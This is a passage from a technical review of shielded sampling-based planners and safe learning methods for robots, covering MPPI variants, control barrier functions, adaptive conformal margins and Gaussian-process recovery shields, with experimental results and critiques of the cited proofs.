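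Neither step guarantees safety. The repair stops after a fixed number of iterations, even if violations remain. The function h also depends only on position, so a car sliding quickly toward the edge may have no action that satisfies the condition. The researchers checked 138,006 states on a grid using a simplified car model and found a suitable action for each one. The full model was too complex to check, but the condition held 99.4% of the time in runs with it. They first described the method as guaranteeing safety, but the published version claims only that its actions tend to keep the car in the safe set.

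In a simulation with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function, Yin, Dawson and colleagues measured a crash rate of 46% for standard MPPI and 2% for Shield-MPPI. A crash meant that the car hit the boundary and stopped. Lighter scrapes were counted separately, and averaged 1.02 per lap for MPPI and 0.13 for Shield-MPPI. Shield-MPPI was also slightly faster, averaging 5.04 m/s against 4.90. An idealised version of MPPI, in which the car always reached the predicted next state despite the disturbances, still had a crash rate of 31%. The poor cost function therefore probably caused most of MPPI's crashes in this test, rather than the disturbances.

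They also tested the two parts of the method separately, with few samples and a short horizon. The repair step alone was about as safe as the full method, while the CBF cost alone helped less. But the repair is slow to compute, so it was limited to four steps in real time. The CBF cost accounts for steps further ahead and gives the repair a better plan to start from. Using both parts, the simulated car had no collisions with only 50 samples and a horizon of about 1.5 seconds.

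The researchers then drove the real AutoRally car on a track with added bumps, using a model that they had calibrated without the bumps.

| Planner | Samples per cycle | Top speed (m/s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 10,000 | 6.31 | 4.30 |
| Shield-MPPI | 10,000 | 7.21 | 4.78 |
| MPPI | 20 | 4.50 | 2.60 |
| Shield-MPPI | 20 | 6.99 | 4.61 |

Shield-MPPI with 20 samples on an ordinary processor was 7% faster on average than MPPI with 10,000 samples on a graphics card, and the researchers observed no collisions. This is good evidence that the method can save computation and tolerate some model error. The dynamics model stayed fixed, so the car did not learn from the bumps.

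### A learned barrier and resampled paths

The hand-written h for the track ignores speed, and a better function is hard to derive for a sliding car. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, train a neural network to supply one. Let c(x) be positive if state x violates a constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For some fixed policy, they define

V(x₀) = max c(x_t) over all future steps t,

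where x_t are the states that this policy visits from x₀. If V(x₀) is zero or negative, the policy never violates the constraint, so x₀ is recoverable.

This is the same test as simulating a backup policy, except that the network stores the result. For the car facing a wall, if c = −d and the policy is full braking, then V = v²/10 − d, which is the car's earlier barrier function with its sign reversed.

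For the racing car, the policy was Shield-MPPI. Before the tests, the researchers ran it in simulation and trained the network on the recorded paths. The planner uses the larger of c and the network's output, so a state that already violates a constraint never counts as safe. The network can still misjudge whether a state is recoverable. The researchers did not try to verify its judgments, because proving properties of a neural network can be intractable.

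Their planner, Neural Shield-MPPI, also avoids wasting simulations on unsafe paths. Suppose half of all random actions are safe at each step and one unsafe action ruins the path. Of 1,000 copies, only about one would survive ten steps, and MPPI would base its plan on that copy alone. Neural Shield-MPPI checks the copies after every step and moves each unsafe copy to the state of a randomly chosen safe one, from which it continues with its own next actions. About 500 copies would move at every step, but all 1,000 would remain useful.

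For an example of this kind, Yin, So and colleagues prove that ordinary sampling roughly doubles the variance of the planned action with every extra step. With resampling and a very large number of copies, the variance stays below a fixed limit. If all copies become unsafe in the same step, there is no safe state to move them to, so the planner has to fall back on a penalty.

In simulation, adding only the resampling to Shield-MPPI gave the same collision rate with 40 samples as the original method had with 190. The full method did much better than the alternatives when the researchers set a target speed of 12 m/s and used only 30 samples on a laptop processor:

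| Planner | Crash rate | Collision rate | Plans per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Shield-MPPI | 4% | 6% | 74 |
| Shield-MPPI | 46% | 70% | 107 |
| MPPI | 98% | 100% | 130 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100% | 100% | 88 |

These results also show how much Shield-MPPI depends on the task, since it almost never crashed in its original tests at lower speeds. When the researchers added random disturbances and varied the target speed, every planner touched the boundary in nearly every run. Neural Shield-MPPI did too, despite its learned barrier, but it almost never left the track completely.

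In a simulation where a drone had to fly through a low, narrow corridor, Neural Shield-MPPI was the only planner that avoided crashes at every horizon tested, including one of just ten steps. With the ten-step horizon, the drone began to descend before any simulated path reached an obstacle, because the network had already rated the states ahead as unsafe. The drone also stayed safe with long horizons, but it often failed to enter the corridor because the planned actions became more random.

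On the real AutoRally car, the researchers replaced the penalty for unsafe states with a reward. Standard MPPI drove to the nearest boundary and crashed, and Shield-MPPI crashed at the first turn. Neural Shield-MPPI completed ten laps without a collision, although the car swerved from side to side. In another test with an excessive target speed, MPPI crashed at the second turn and Shield-MPPI at the seventh, while Neural Shield-MPPI did not crash. These are demanding tests, but ten clean laps don't rule out a crash rate of up to about one lap in four.

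The method has no final filter, so its average of safe paths can still be unsafe. Yin, So and colleagues prove that the average is safe if the set of safe action sequences is *convex*, meaning that every average of safe sequences is also safe. They acknowledge that obstacles usually break this condition, but their planner rarely crashed on a simulated track with obstacles. The dynamics model and the network stay fixed while the robot drives.

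### Filtering the samples and the final action

*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) filters every simulated path and then the average. Before the robot starts, the method uses *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* to find the recoverable states. For each state on a grid, it calculates the robot's smallest future distance from failure if the robot acted as well as possible against the worst disturbances in a given range. A positive distance means the robot can stay safe. The calculation also gives the best escape action for each state.

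During planning, the program checks every step of every simulated path. If a path reaches the edge of the recoverable set, the program replaces the random action with the escape action and continues the simulation. All the paths are then safe in the model, so the program scores them only on how well they perform the task. Averaging two safe swerves may still steer the robot into an obstacle, so the program applies the same filter to the first averaged action before the robot executes it.

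A filter used only after planning also prevents the collision, but it does not improve the paths that the planner compares. For example, if all the paths in a tight bend run off the track, MPPI averages them and the filter has to override the result. With filtered simulations, the same random perturbations produce paths that stay on the track, and the planner can favour the fastest.

Borquez and colleagues compared these options in a simulated 10 × 10 m area with 40 round obstacles. The robot moved at a constant 2 m/s and had 20 seconds to reach a goal. Each planner attempted the same 100 trips, and every trip ended at the goal, in a collision, or when time ran out.

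| Planner | Reached goal, 1,000 samples | Collided, 1,000 samples | Reached goal, 60 samples | Collided, 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions | 49% | 50% | 11% | 89% |
| Penalty for unrecoverable states | 72% | 7% | 43% | 36% |
| Penalty for collisions, final filter | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Penalty for unrecoverable states, final filter | 74% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Shield-MPPI | 83% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
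| DualGuard-MPPI | 99% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Penalising unrecoverable states accounts for danger beyond the horizon, and with 1,000 samples it cut collisions from 50% to 7%. The remaining collisions, and the much higher rate with 60 samples, show that knowing which states are recoverable is not enough if the planner uses that knowledge only in its cost function. The final filter prevented all collisions even with 60 samples, but many robots failed to reach the goal in time. Filtering the simulated paths mostly solved that problem. The Shield-MPPI in this comparison used the precomputed safety values as its barrier, so it had better information than the original version.

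The advantage was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with random errors in its actions. DualGuard-MPPI reached the goal in 75 of 100 runs, compared with 68 for a collision penalty with a final filter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither method had a collision. Collisions occurred in 21 runs with Shield-MPPI and in 86 with the collision penalty but no filter.

Borquez and colleagues also raced a miniature car with a top speed of 1.4 m/s. The planners that used only penalties failed at a tight turn. The average lap took 15.06 seconds with DualGuard-MPPI, 16.21 with Shield-MPPI, and about 16.4 to 16.5 with the planners that had only a final filter. Filtering 1,000 paths of 100 steps raised the computing time from about 1.8 to 2.5 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available.

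DualGuard-MPPI requires known dynamics, a bound on the disturbances and a map of the obstacles. It does not learn during operation, and new obstacles would require another long calculation. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yin, So and colleagues put the practical limit at about five, though the quadrotor had six. Didier and colleagues point out that more complex robots require a simplified model, whose errors weaken the safety guarantee.

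### Shaping the samples for several robots

*CoRL-MPPI* (Dergachev, Pshenitsyn and colleagues, 2025) changes the Gaussian distribution from which the planner samples actions, to keep robots that plan independently from colliding. A standard collision-avoidance rule sets linear limits on each robot's next velocity. At each of the first three steps of the plan, the planner shifts and narrows the Gaussian until its samples meet these limits with a chosen probability. *BC-MPPI* (2025) also reshapes the samples, but uses a probabilistic model of the constraints.

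Linear limits define a convex set, so if every sampled first action satisfies them, the average does too. This also means the limits can't allow both −1 and +1 while forbidding 0, so the robot in effect has to choose a side before it samples.

Half of the 1,500 samples also follow a policy that the researchers trained beforehand in simulation to cooperate with other robots. Two-wheeled robots succeeded in every run in three test layouts. Car-like robots, which can't turn on the spot, collided in 3% of runs in one layout where all the robots had to cross a circle. They collided in 8% of runs in that layout when they used a similar planner without the learned policy. The learned policy was not safe by itself and led to collisions in 92% of runs in a corridor layout.

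Dergachev and colleagues call the method provably safe, but their proof limits the probability of a collision rather than ruling one out, as the 3% result shows. They tested the method only in simulation, with known robot dynamics and a fixed policy, and leave adapting the policy during operation to future work.

### Inside the planner, after it, or both?

Building safety only into the planner can be enough if an occasional violation is acceptable, or if nobody can compute a trusted filter for the robot. This approach greatly reduced crashes on AutoRally, where the worst outcome was a damaged model car. But MPPI can average safe samples into an unsafe action, and that alone is a good reason to check the final action too when a person is nearby.

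Adding a filter after the planner is the simplest change to an existing robot, and it suits a robot that rarely comes close to its limits. If the filter often intervenes, the robot's real motion differs from the planned motion. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, note that this can cause repeated interventions and make the robot oscillate. They therefore apply the same CBF filter to both the simulated paths and the executed action. DualGuard-MPPI also filters both, using its precomputed values.

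Using both is most worthwhile when a robot must work close to a hard limit, as in racing or in a narrow passage. But the check must be fast. The miniature car's planner checked 1,000 paths of 100 steps each, 50 times a second, or 5 million states per second. It is feasible to look up stored values at that rate. If each check instead simulated 21 steps of a backup policy, the planner would need about 105 million model steps per second, more than 20 times as many as MPPI needed on AutoRally.

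The filter inside the planner must also not be too cautious. Coker and Cui examine a method that combines several barrier functions into one smooth function, which is always lower than the smallest of them. With the setting in their example, it is 0.46 lower where two barriers are equal. In a gap between two obstacles, the true barrier value reached at most 0.40, so the combined value was negative throughout the gap and the filter kept every path out of it, however many samples the planner drew. Their own filter enforces each barrier condition separately and leaves the gap open.

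Didier and colleagues instead combine the averaging and the safety check in one optimisation. They minimise the same weighted sum of squares as MPPI, but allow only action sequences that satisfy the constraints and end in an invariant set. In the steering example, the answer would be −0.6 or +0.6 rather than 0. They report better safety and performance than MPPI alone in simulated navigation and racing. The solver has only a few iterations to find a safe sequence, so a real robot would still need a fallback in case it fails.

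All these experiments test safe planning rather than safe exploration, because no robot updated its dynamics model as it moved. While a robot is still learning its dynamics, one model error can make both the simulations and the filter wrong, so the check on the final action needs its own margin for model error.

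## What happens when MPPI explores behind a shield while the model is being learned?

If a robot is still learning its dynamics, its shield needs a margin for model error. Two closely related systems, which both explore with Thompson sampling and plan with MPPI, set the size of this margin differently. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, calculate it from assumptions about the noise and the accuracy of the first model. SafeCARL, by Zhou and colleagues, measures it from the model's recent errors.

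### One episode of learning

Neither system learns the dynamics from nothing. An engineer supplies a *nominal model*, usually derived from physics, and the program learns only how the real robot differs from it. In SafeCARL the next state is

x_{k+1} = f̂(x_k) + ĝ(x_k)u_k + d(x_k, u_k),

where f̂ and ĝ make up the nominal model and d is the unknown part. For a car, d might include a headwind and worn brakes.

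Each episode follows the loop of planning, shielding and refitting from the first section. Before each episode, the program fits d to the data from all earlier episodes by *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. This gives a best estimate of the weights and a matrix that describes how uncertain they are. MPPI plans with weights drawn at random around the best estimate, while the shield applies the CBF condition, plus a margin, to the best estimate's predictions. After the robot executes the corrected action, the program subtracts the nominal model's prediction from the state the robot reaches, which gives a new measurement of d for the next fit.

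The planner and the shield therefore use different models. The random draw helps the robot explore, but there is no reason to risk using it in the shield. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, the car hit the wall because the sampled braking rate was too high. A shield using the best estimate of 4 m/s² would have made it brake in time, at 12.5 m.

Luo and colleagues use the drawn model in both the planner and the shield, so an optimistic draw also makes the shield more permissive, and their guarantee has to cover every model the program might draw. SafeCARL avoids this, although an error in its estimate can still cause mistakes in both.

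### Dynamics that are linear in the action

SafeCARL restricts the unknown part to the form d(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u, where a and b can depend on the state in complicated ways but the action enters linearly. Arms, cart-poles and quadrotors all have such dynamics, which control engineers call *control-affine*. Many earlier methods learned only a(x) and assumed the engineer knew exactly how the action affects the robot.

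Suppose a car's worn brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration. The program commands an acceleration of −5 m/s² and measures −4, a difference of +1. A model that ignores the action would predict the same +1 for every command. For a command of −2.5 it would predict −1.5, although the actual acceleration would be −2, and it would predict that a coasting car speeds up. A model with a b(x) term can learn that the difference is −0.2u, which is correct for all three commands.

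The program represents a and b as weighted sums of 100 sines and cosines of the state with randomly chosen frequencies, known as *random Fourier features*. The regression then has an exact formula that uses only running totals of the data, so solving it takes no longer as the dataset grows. With an exact Gaussian process, the computation would grow with the cube of the number of data points.

The linear form also makes the shield's correction easy to compute. The predicted next state changes in proportion to the action, so if h is *concave* (curving downward, like the car's d − v²/10), the predicted h is also concave in the action. The allowed actions then form one connected region without dents or holes, and a standard solver can reliably find the nearest allowed action. The margin stays fixed while the solver runs. With a Gaussian process, the margin usually comes from the predicted variance,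 which changes with the action and makes the problem harder.

With the linear form, Zhou and colleagues measured average solving times of 0.38 milliseconds for the cart-pole and 0.44 milliseconds for the quadrotor. With random features that mix the state and action, the times were 2.51 and 3.27 milliseconds. The linear form was about seven times faster (they report roughly eight), but the two versions also used different solvers.

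Even with linear dynamics, the shape of h can split the allowed actions into two separate groups. This can happen when a robot must stay outside a round obstacle, because it can pass on either side. Every safe set in SafeCARL's tests was a rounded region that the robot had to stay inside, so the tests did not cover this case.

### A margin calculated from assumptions

Luo and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with a known spread. They subtract the following margin from the predicted h:

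Lσ√(2n ln(Hn/q)).

L is the most h can change per unit change in the state, σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of state variables, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The permitted probability of a violation over the whole episode is q.

The formula comes from bounding the noise over a whole episode, which contains Hn separate noise values. The probability that at least one exceeds a level p is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is no more than Hn·exp(−p²/(2σ²)). Setting this bound equal to q and solving for p gives a level that all the noise values will probably stay below. If they do, the noise can reduce h by at most L√n·p in any step, so the margin is L√n·p.

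With four state variables, 200 steps and q = 0.02, the margin is about 9.2Lσ. For an episode ten times as long, it is 10.2Lσ. Covering a whole episode adds little to the margin because very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution. The effects of a gust of wind or a patch of ice may not be normally distributed, and the guarantee would then be too optimistic.

This margin covers only noise. To deal with model error, Luo and colleagues assume that the initial data are good enough for every plausible model to predict the next state to within a small error ε, for every state and action. The robot may then leave the safe set slightly, but h never falls below roughly −Lε/γ. If model error could reduce the car's h by 0.05 m per step and γ were 0.5, the car might stop 0.1 m past the line. An engineer could compensate by moving the line back 0.1 m. The assumption about the initial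 data is much harder to satisfy, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the first model could be arbitrarily bad.

One experiment tested the value of exploration with a simulated wheeled robot in an unknown wind field, which included an area of strong, steady wind that could help push it along. After ten episodes, the robot that used Thompson sampling had a total reward of −118.6. A planner that knew the wind scored −117.6, and one that ignored it scored −159.5. A robot that always planned with the best-estimate model scored only −152.0, because it settled on a route that missed the strong wind and so never learned about it. These runs had no obstacle, so they show the benefit of exploration but do not test the shield.

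In a pendulum task, the nominal model overestimated both the mass and length by 80%. The pendulum exceeded its angle limits when the shield relied on this model alone, but stayed within them when the shield used the learned model. However, Luo and colleagues measured the angles in separate tests after each training episode, not during exploration.

Regret also provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as it does for LC³. The proof is for an ideal planner that accounts for the safety condition when choosing a policy. In the practical version, MPPI ignores the condition and the shield corrects each action afterwards, so the bound does not strictly apply.

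### A margin measured from recent errors

SafeCARL measures prediction errors instead of assuming normal noise. After each step, the program stores the size of the difference between the value of h it predicted and the value the robot reached. *Conformal prediction* turns these errors into a margin. With n stored errors and a permitted miss rate α, it sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin, where the brackets mean rounding up.

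Suppose the car's last nine errors were 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin S is the eighth-smallest error, 0.5 m. If the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the probability that the next error exceeds S is at most 20%. This holds for any error distribution and any kind of model.

A learning robot's errors are not exchangeable, since the model changes with each refit and the robot keeps entering new situations. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the miss rate after every prediction:

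α_{k+1} = α_k + δ(α − e_k).

Here α is the target, α_k is the value used at step k, δ is a learning rate, and e_k is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. If the car's next error is 0.7 m, it exceeds the 0.5 m margin, so e_k = 1. With δ = 0.1, α_k falls from 0.2 to 0.12, and the rule now selects the largest of the ten stored errors, so the margin grows to 0.9 m. Each error within the margin raises α_k slightly, which gradually shrinks the margin. A larger δ makes the margin react faster but fluctuate more.

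Zhou and colleagues give the correct formula but misdescribe its effect. They write that a successful prediction increases α_k and thereby enlarges the prediction region, but a larger α_k makes the region smaller. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) describe the direction correctly for an earlier version of the system in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, so the error is probably a slip in wording. Copying it into code would be dangerous because the shield would become less cautious after each miss.

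The margin enters the shield's condition as

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state) + S.

The car is again 12 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, with h = 2 and γ = 0.5. Without a margin, the predicted h after the next step must be at least 1, which allows any acceleration up to 0. With a margin of S = 0.5, it must be at least 1.5. Since h(next) = 1 − 0.205u − 0.001u², the car must now brake at about 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the prediction is off by at most 0.5 m, the true h will still be at least 1, as the original condition required.

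### Results on the cart-pole and quadrotor

Zhou and colleagues tested SafeCARL in two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart had to balance a pole while keeping its position p and speed v within 1 − p²/2.5² − v²/3² ≥ 0. The nominal model overestimated the cart's mass by 50% and underestimated the pole's mass by 50% and the pole's length by 20%. In the second, a quadrotor had to fly to a point at a height of 3.0 while keeping its height z and vertical speed w within 1 − z²/3.2² − w²/3.5² ≥ 0. The nominal model underestimated the quadrotor's mass by 20% and left out the wind. The goal was deliberately close to the limit, as h, the left side of the inequality, is only about 0.12 when the quadrotor hovers there.

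MPPI simulated 500 action sequences per cycle in both tasks, each 50 steps long for the cart-pole and 30 for the quadrotor. The shield used γ = 0.7 and a target miss rate of 2%. Each experiment ran 100 times, and a run counted as safe only if h stayed positive throughout all its training episodes.

| Method | Cart-pole, safe runs | Cart-pole, average lowest h | Quadrotor, safe runs | Quadrotor, average lowest h |
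|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC³ without a shield | 0% | −1.69 | 0% | −0.26 |
| CBF without a margin | 19% | −0.013 | 0% | −0.029 |
| SafeCARL | 100% | 0.042 | 98% | 0.010 |

The margin clearly made violations rare instead of frequent. However, violations under the plain CBF were usually very small. A lowest h of −0.013 corresponds to a cart that stops about 1.6 cm beyond its 2.5 m limit. A small fixed margin chosen by hand might also have prevented most of these violations, but Zhou and colleagues did not test one, so it is hard to tell how much the adaptive part of the method contributed.

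The quadrotor result also leaves open how far the two failed runs went past the limit. The lowest h averaged 0.010 with a reported spread of ±0.026. If the 100 values were normally distributed with that spread, about a third would be negative, yet only two were. The distribution must be lopsided, possibly because those two runs went well past the limit.

There is less evidence on reward, and none of it measures how much reward the robot gives up because of the shield. The researchers show learning curves for a version without a shield. On the cart-pole, this version performed about as well as a planner with the true dynamics and levelled off after roughly ten episodes. It did better than LC³ with ordinary random features in both tasks. In a further task, the full system flew the quadrotor along a figure-eight path more accurately than LC³ did, judging by the plotted paths from the final episode.

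All of these tests were in simulation, and the nominal model had the right equations with some incorrect parameter values. Real robots also have friction, motor delays and imperfect sensors, which may not fit the control-affine form. Zhou and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

### Why 98% safe runs do not confirm a 2% bound

Zhou and colleagues state that the results are within the predefined failure probability of 2%. However, the 2% target refers to the share of individual steps at which the prediction error exceeds the margin, while the table counts whole runs, each with many episodes.

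Over a run of 2,000 steps, a miss rate of 2% allows 40 misses. Nearly all the runs could still be safe because most misses do no harm. An error counts as a miss even if the robot ended up safer than predicted. A miss also matters little when the robot is far from its limit, and some shortfall is harmless even when the shield is active. In the car example, a predicted h of 1.5 and a true h of 0.6 would be a large miss, but the car could still stop in time.

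The experiment is therefore encouraging, but the theory does not predict its result. The true failure rates are also uncertain, because two failures in 100 runs are compatible with a rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and zero failures with a rate of up to about 3%.

An engineer could try to get a guarantee for the whole run by lowering the permitted miss rate per step to 0.001%, which would keep the total over 2,000 steps to at most 2%. The conformal rule would then need at least 99,999 stored errors to produce a finite margin. With fewer, the position it calculates would be past the end of the list. Luo and colleagues can cover a whole episode with far less data because they assume the shape of the noise distribution, so they can calculate how rare large values are without having seen any.

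The central theorem of the SafeCARL paper also has its arrow pointing the wrong way. Let G be the predicted h(next) minus (1 − γ)h(current), and let G* be the true value of the same quantity. The theorem reads

P(G* ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α ⇒ G − S ≥ 0.

This implication would mean that every action that is safe enough passes the shield, which is false. If a model always predicts h too low by 0.5 m, the margin S settles at 0.5. An action with G = 0.3 then has a true value of G* = 0.8, so it always satisfies the CBF condition, but G − S is −0.2 and the shield rejects it. Safety requires the opposite implication, that every action that passes is safe enough, and the accompanying proof is an argument for that one. The 2025 version of the method also states the implication in the wrong direction.

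Reversing the arrow does not fully repair the theorem, because the proof assumes that the margin covers the error with probability 1 − α at every step. Gibbs and Candès prove only that the long-run fraction of misses approaches α. Their result holds for any sequence of errors, but it does not determine when the misses occur.

For example, with a target of 2% and a learning rate of 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, α_k rises from 0.02 to 0.07 if a car drives gently for 500 steps without a miss. Each miss lowers it by only 0.0049, so the method could then allow up to 15 misses in a row. At ten steps per second, a car moving at 10 m/s would travel 15 m with too small a margin, and the long-run average would still be within its bound. A learning robot could plausibly fail this way, because its errors tend to grow all at once when it tries something new.

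Misses can also concentrate in the steps where the shield changes the robot's action. If those are only 5% of all steps, an overall miss rate of 2% could mean that the margin is too small in 40% of them. Most of the stored errors would come from easy driving and would provide little information about emergency braking.

Better methods can reduce the problem. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) analyses a close variant of the update and shows that holding the long-run average very close to its target makes the probability of a miss at each step less accurate. Each observation moves the margin by at least a fixed amount, so this probability keeps oscillating even when the errors are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. If the average may approach its target more slowly, with a deviation that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps, another algorithm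 can make the probability at each step about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction does. That seems better suited to a shield, though a robot's errors rarely come from an unchanging distribution.

Gibbs and Candès also derived a bound on coverage over shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that this bound assumes the model is never refitted. SafeCARL violates that assumption because it refits its model after every episode. The 2022 paper gives a short-term bound that doesn't need the assumption, but for a different version of the update.

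### Before the robot has recorded any errors

At the first step there are no errors to sort. With a 2% target, the conformal rule gives a finite margin only after 49 errors. Until then, the guarantee would require an infinite margin, and Zhou and colleagues do not specify what margin SafeCARL uses instead.

The first model is also a problem because, with no earlier episodes, the regression's best estimate of d is zero and the shield initially relies on the nominal model alone. The 2025 version of the method starts from a safely collected dataset. Zhou, Zhang and Luo explain that the program otherwise has no sound basis for its first estimate of uncertainty. Luo and colleagues need initial data for the same reason. The SafeCARL algorithm lists no such dataset among its inputs.

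The gap may have done no harm in the simulations, because the quadrotor started at the origin, where h has its maximum of 1, and could record many errors before it came near the limit. A car that starts 12 m from a wall at 10 m/s could not do this. On a real robot, an engineer would have to set a cautious starting margin or drive the robot well away from danger until the program had recorded enough errors.

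### When no action passes the shield

A true CBF guarantees that some action always satisfies the condition, but this guarantee no longer holds once the shield adds a margin. Full braking leaves the car's h unchanged, so the car can satisfy h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h + S only if γh ≥ S. With γ = 0.5 and S = 0.5, the program has no solution when h is below 1 m, even though the car could still stop in time.

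Even an error that the margin fully covers can bring the car into this situation. At h = 1 the shield allows only full braking, with a predicted h of 1 after the step. If the prediction is 0.5 m too high, the actual h is 0.5. The next step then requires an h of at least 0.75, which even full braking cannot reach. The induction argument for a CBF's safety requires an acceptable action at every step, so it fails here.

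As the margin grows, the car is more likely to have no acceptable action. If several misses raised S to 1.2 m, the car would need h ≥ 2.4, so at h = 2 it would suddenly have none. If α_k falls below zero, Gibbs and Candès use an infinite prediction set, which guarantees that the next prediction is not a miss. Their proof of long-run coverage depends on this step, which a forecaster can always take but a robot cannot, because no action satisfies an infinite margin.

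Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, where a simulated drone had to dodge a thrown frisbee. They capped the margin at the largest physically possible error, and their safety guarantee assumes that the planner finds a solution at every step. In 1,000 simulations per setting, the planner did so in only 84% of runs with a target miss rate of 2.5% and 81% with a target of 5%. In those runs, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time. A simpler method that assumed normally distributed errors found solutions in about 97% of runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high, and suggest adding a backup controller.

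Luo and colleagues also warn that their program may have no solution, and SafeCARL's algorithm has no fallback for this case. In the car example, full braking would keep h at 0.5 m and prevent the crash. A quadrotor near its height limit has no equally simple emergency action, because cutting thrust slows its climb but may leave it falling. A backup policy like those in model predictive shielding could take over, but the shield would have to check it with the same learned model, whose errors would add up over the whole recovery instead of a single step.

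## What other safe methods rely on a learned model?

SafeCARL uses its learned model to predict one step ahead and adds a margin for error. Other methods use a learned model to certify a region of states, to check that the robot can get back to safety, to train a filter or to choose a whole policy. In each case, the robot still needs data from places it cannot yet show to be safe.

### A certified region that grows

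In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) proved that a robot can start with a small certified region, collect data only inside it, and use those data to certify a larger one.

The region they certify is a *region of attraction*. A robot that starts in it never leaves and eventually settles at a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. To find one, they use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, those states form a region of attraction, just as a ball that only rolls downhill cannot climb out of a bowl. For a mechanical system, the total energy is often a good choice of v.

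With a learned model, the next value of v is uncertain. A Gaussian process predicts the next state μ with uncertainty σ, and a factor β widens the uncertainty until it covers the true dynamics with high probability. A state x and action u pass the test if

v(μ) + L_v βσ < v(x) − Lτ,

where L_v is the steepest slope of v. The left side is the highest value that v could plausibly have after the step. The computer can test only a grid of states, so the term Lτ covers the gaps between them. Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L limits how much the change in v can vary over that distance.

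Suppose v(x) = |x|, so L_v = 1, and the model predicts that the robot will move from x = 1 to 0.8. If βσ is 0.3, the robot could end up at 1.1, further from the goal than it started, so the test fails. If more data reduce βσ to 0.1, the worst plausible value is 0.9, and the test passes as long as Lτ is below 0.1.

After each update of the model, the program looks for the policy with the largest region in which every grid point passes. It then picks an informative measurement that will not take the robot out of this region, and repeats the process. In an illustrative example, the region reached its largest possible size after 30 measurements.

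The region can grow because the dynamics are smooth. In the first section, a car that had only ever braked from below 5 m/s had no safe way to learn about higher speeds. But if its braking changes smoothly with speed, stops from 4.9 m/s also provide information about 5.1 m/s, and the car can raise its limit gradually. A patch of ice with a sharp edge would break this assumption.

The proof requires a limit on how abruptly the dynamics and the policy can change, uncertainty estimates that cover the true dynamics everywhere, a suitable Lyapunov function, and an initial policy that works in some small region. The dynamics must also have no random noise, although the measurements may. Under these conditions, a single probability covers every region that the program certifies during learning, so the risk does not build up from one round to the next.

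The grid is the main practical obstacle because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in DualGuard-MPPI. Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, where it improved a neural network policy without the pendulum ever falling.

### Checking a way back with a Gaussian process

A shield can avoid the grid by checking only the robot's current state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli replace the known dynamics in model predictive shielding with a Gaussian process learned during training. An engineer must still supply a backup policy and an invariant set.

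The shield predicts the result of the proposed action and then of the backup policy for up to N steps. Each prediction is a normal distribution, which becomes the input to the next. The model is nonlinear, so its output is not exactly normal. The shield therefore approximates each output with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This gives an ellipsoid of likely states for every step. The shield allows the action if all the ellipsoids are in the safe set and the last is also in the invariant set.

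To limit the total risk over a run, the shield allows each step a small share of it. For example, a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step.

Such a small share would be a problem for the shield of Bastani and colleagues, which simulates many random recoveries. At 99% confidence, it would need about 46,000 successful simulations to certify a risk of 0.01%, and 460,000 for 0.001%. With a normal distribution, the same tenfold reduction in risk only widens the interval from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations. In a timing test on the cart-pole with a 20-step recovery, the ellipsoids took 1.65 seconds and 5,000 sampled paths took 35.6 seconds, both far too slow to balance a real pole.

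Goodall and Belardinelli say they used a risk of 0.001% per step, but most of the safety bounds they list fit 0.01%. They also give 46,000 as the number of simulations for 0.001%. Both look like slips by a factor of ten.

A more serious problem is that the proof underestimates the risk. A 20-step recovery succeeds only if the robot's state stays within all 20 ellipsoids, but the proof counts only the risk of it falling outside one. If each ellipsoid had a 0.001% chance of missing the true state, a recovery could fail with a probability of up to 0.02%, and the total over 1,000 steps could reach 20% instead of 1%. The size of the ellipsoids also comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is correct for a single straight limit, such as a wall. But with four state variables, an ellipsoid with a radius of 3.82 standard deviations, the default in the experiments, leaves out about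 0.6% of the probability. Larger ellipsoids would fix both errors with little extra computation, though the shield would intervene more often.

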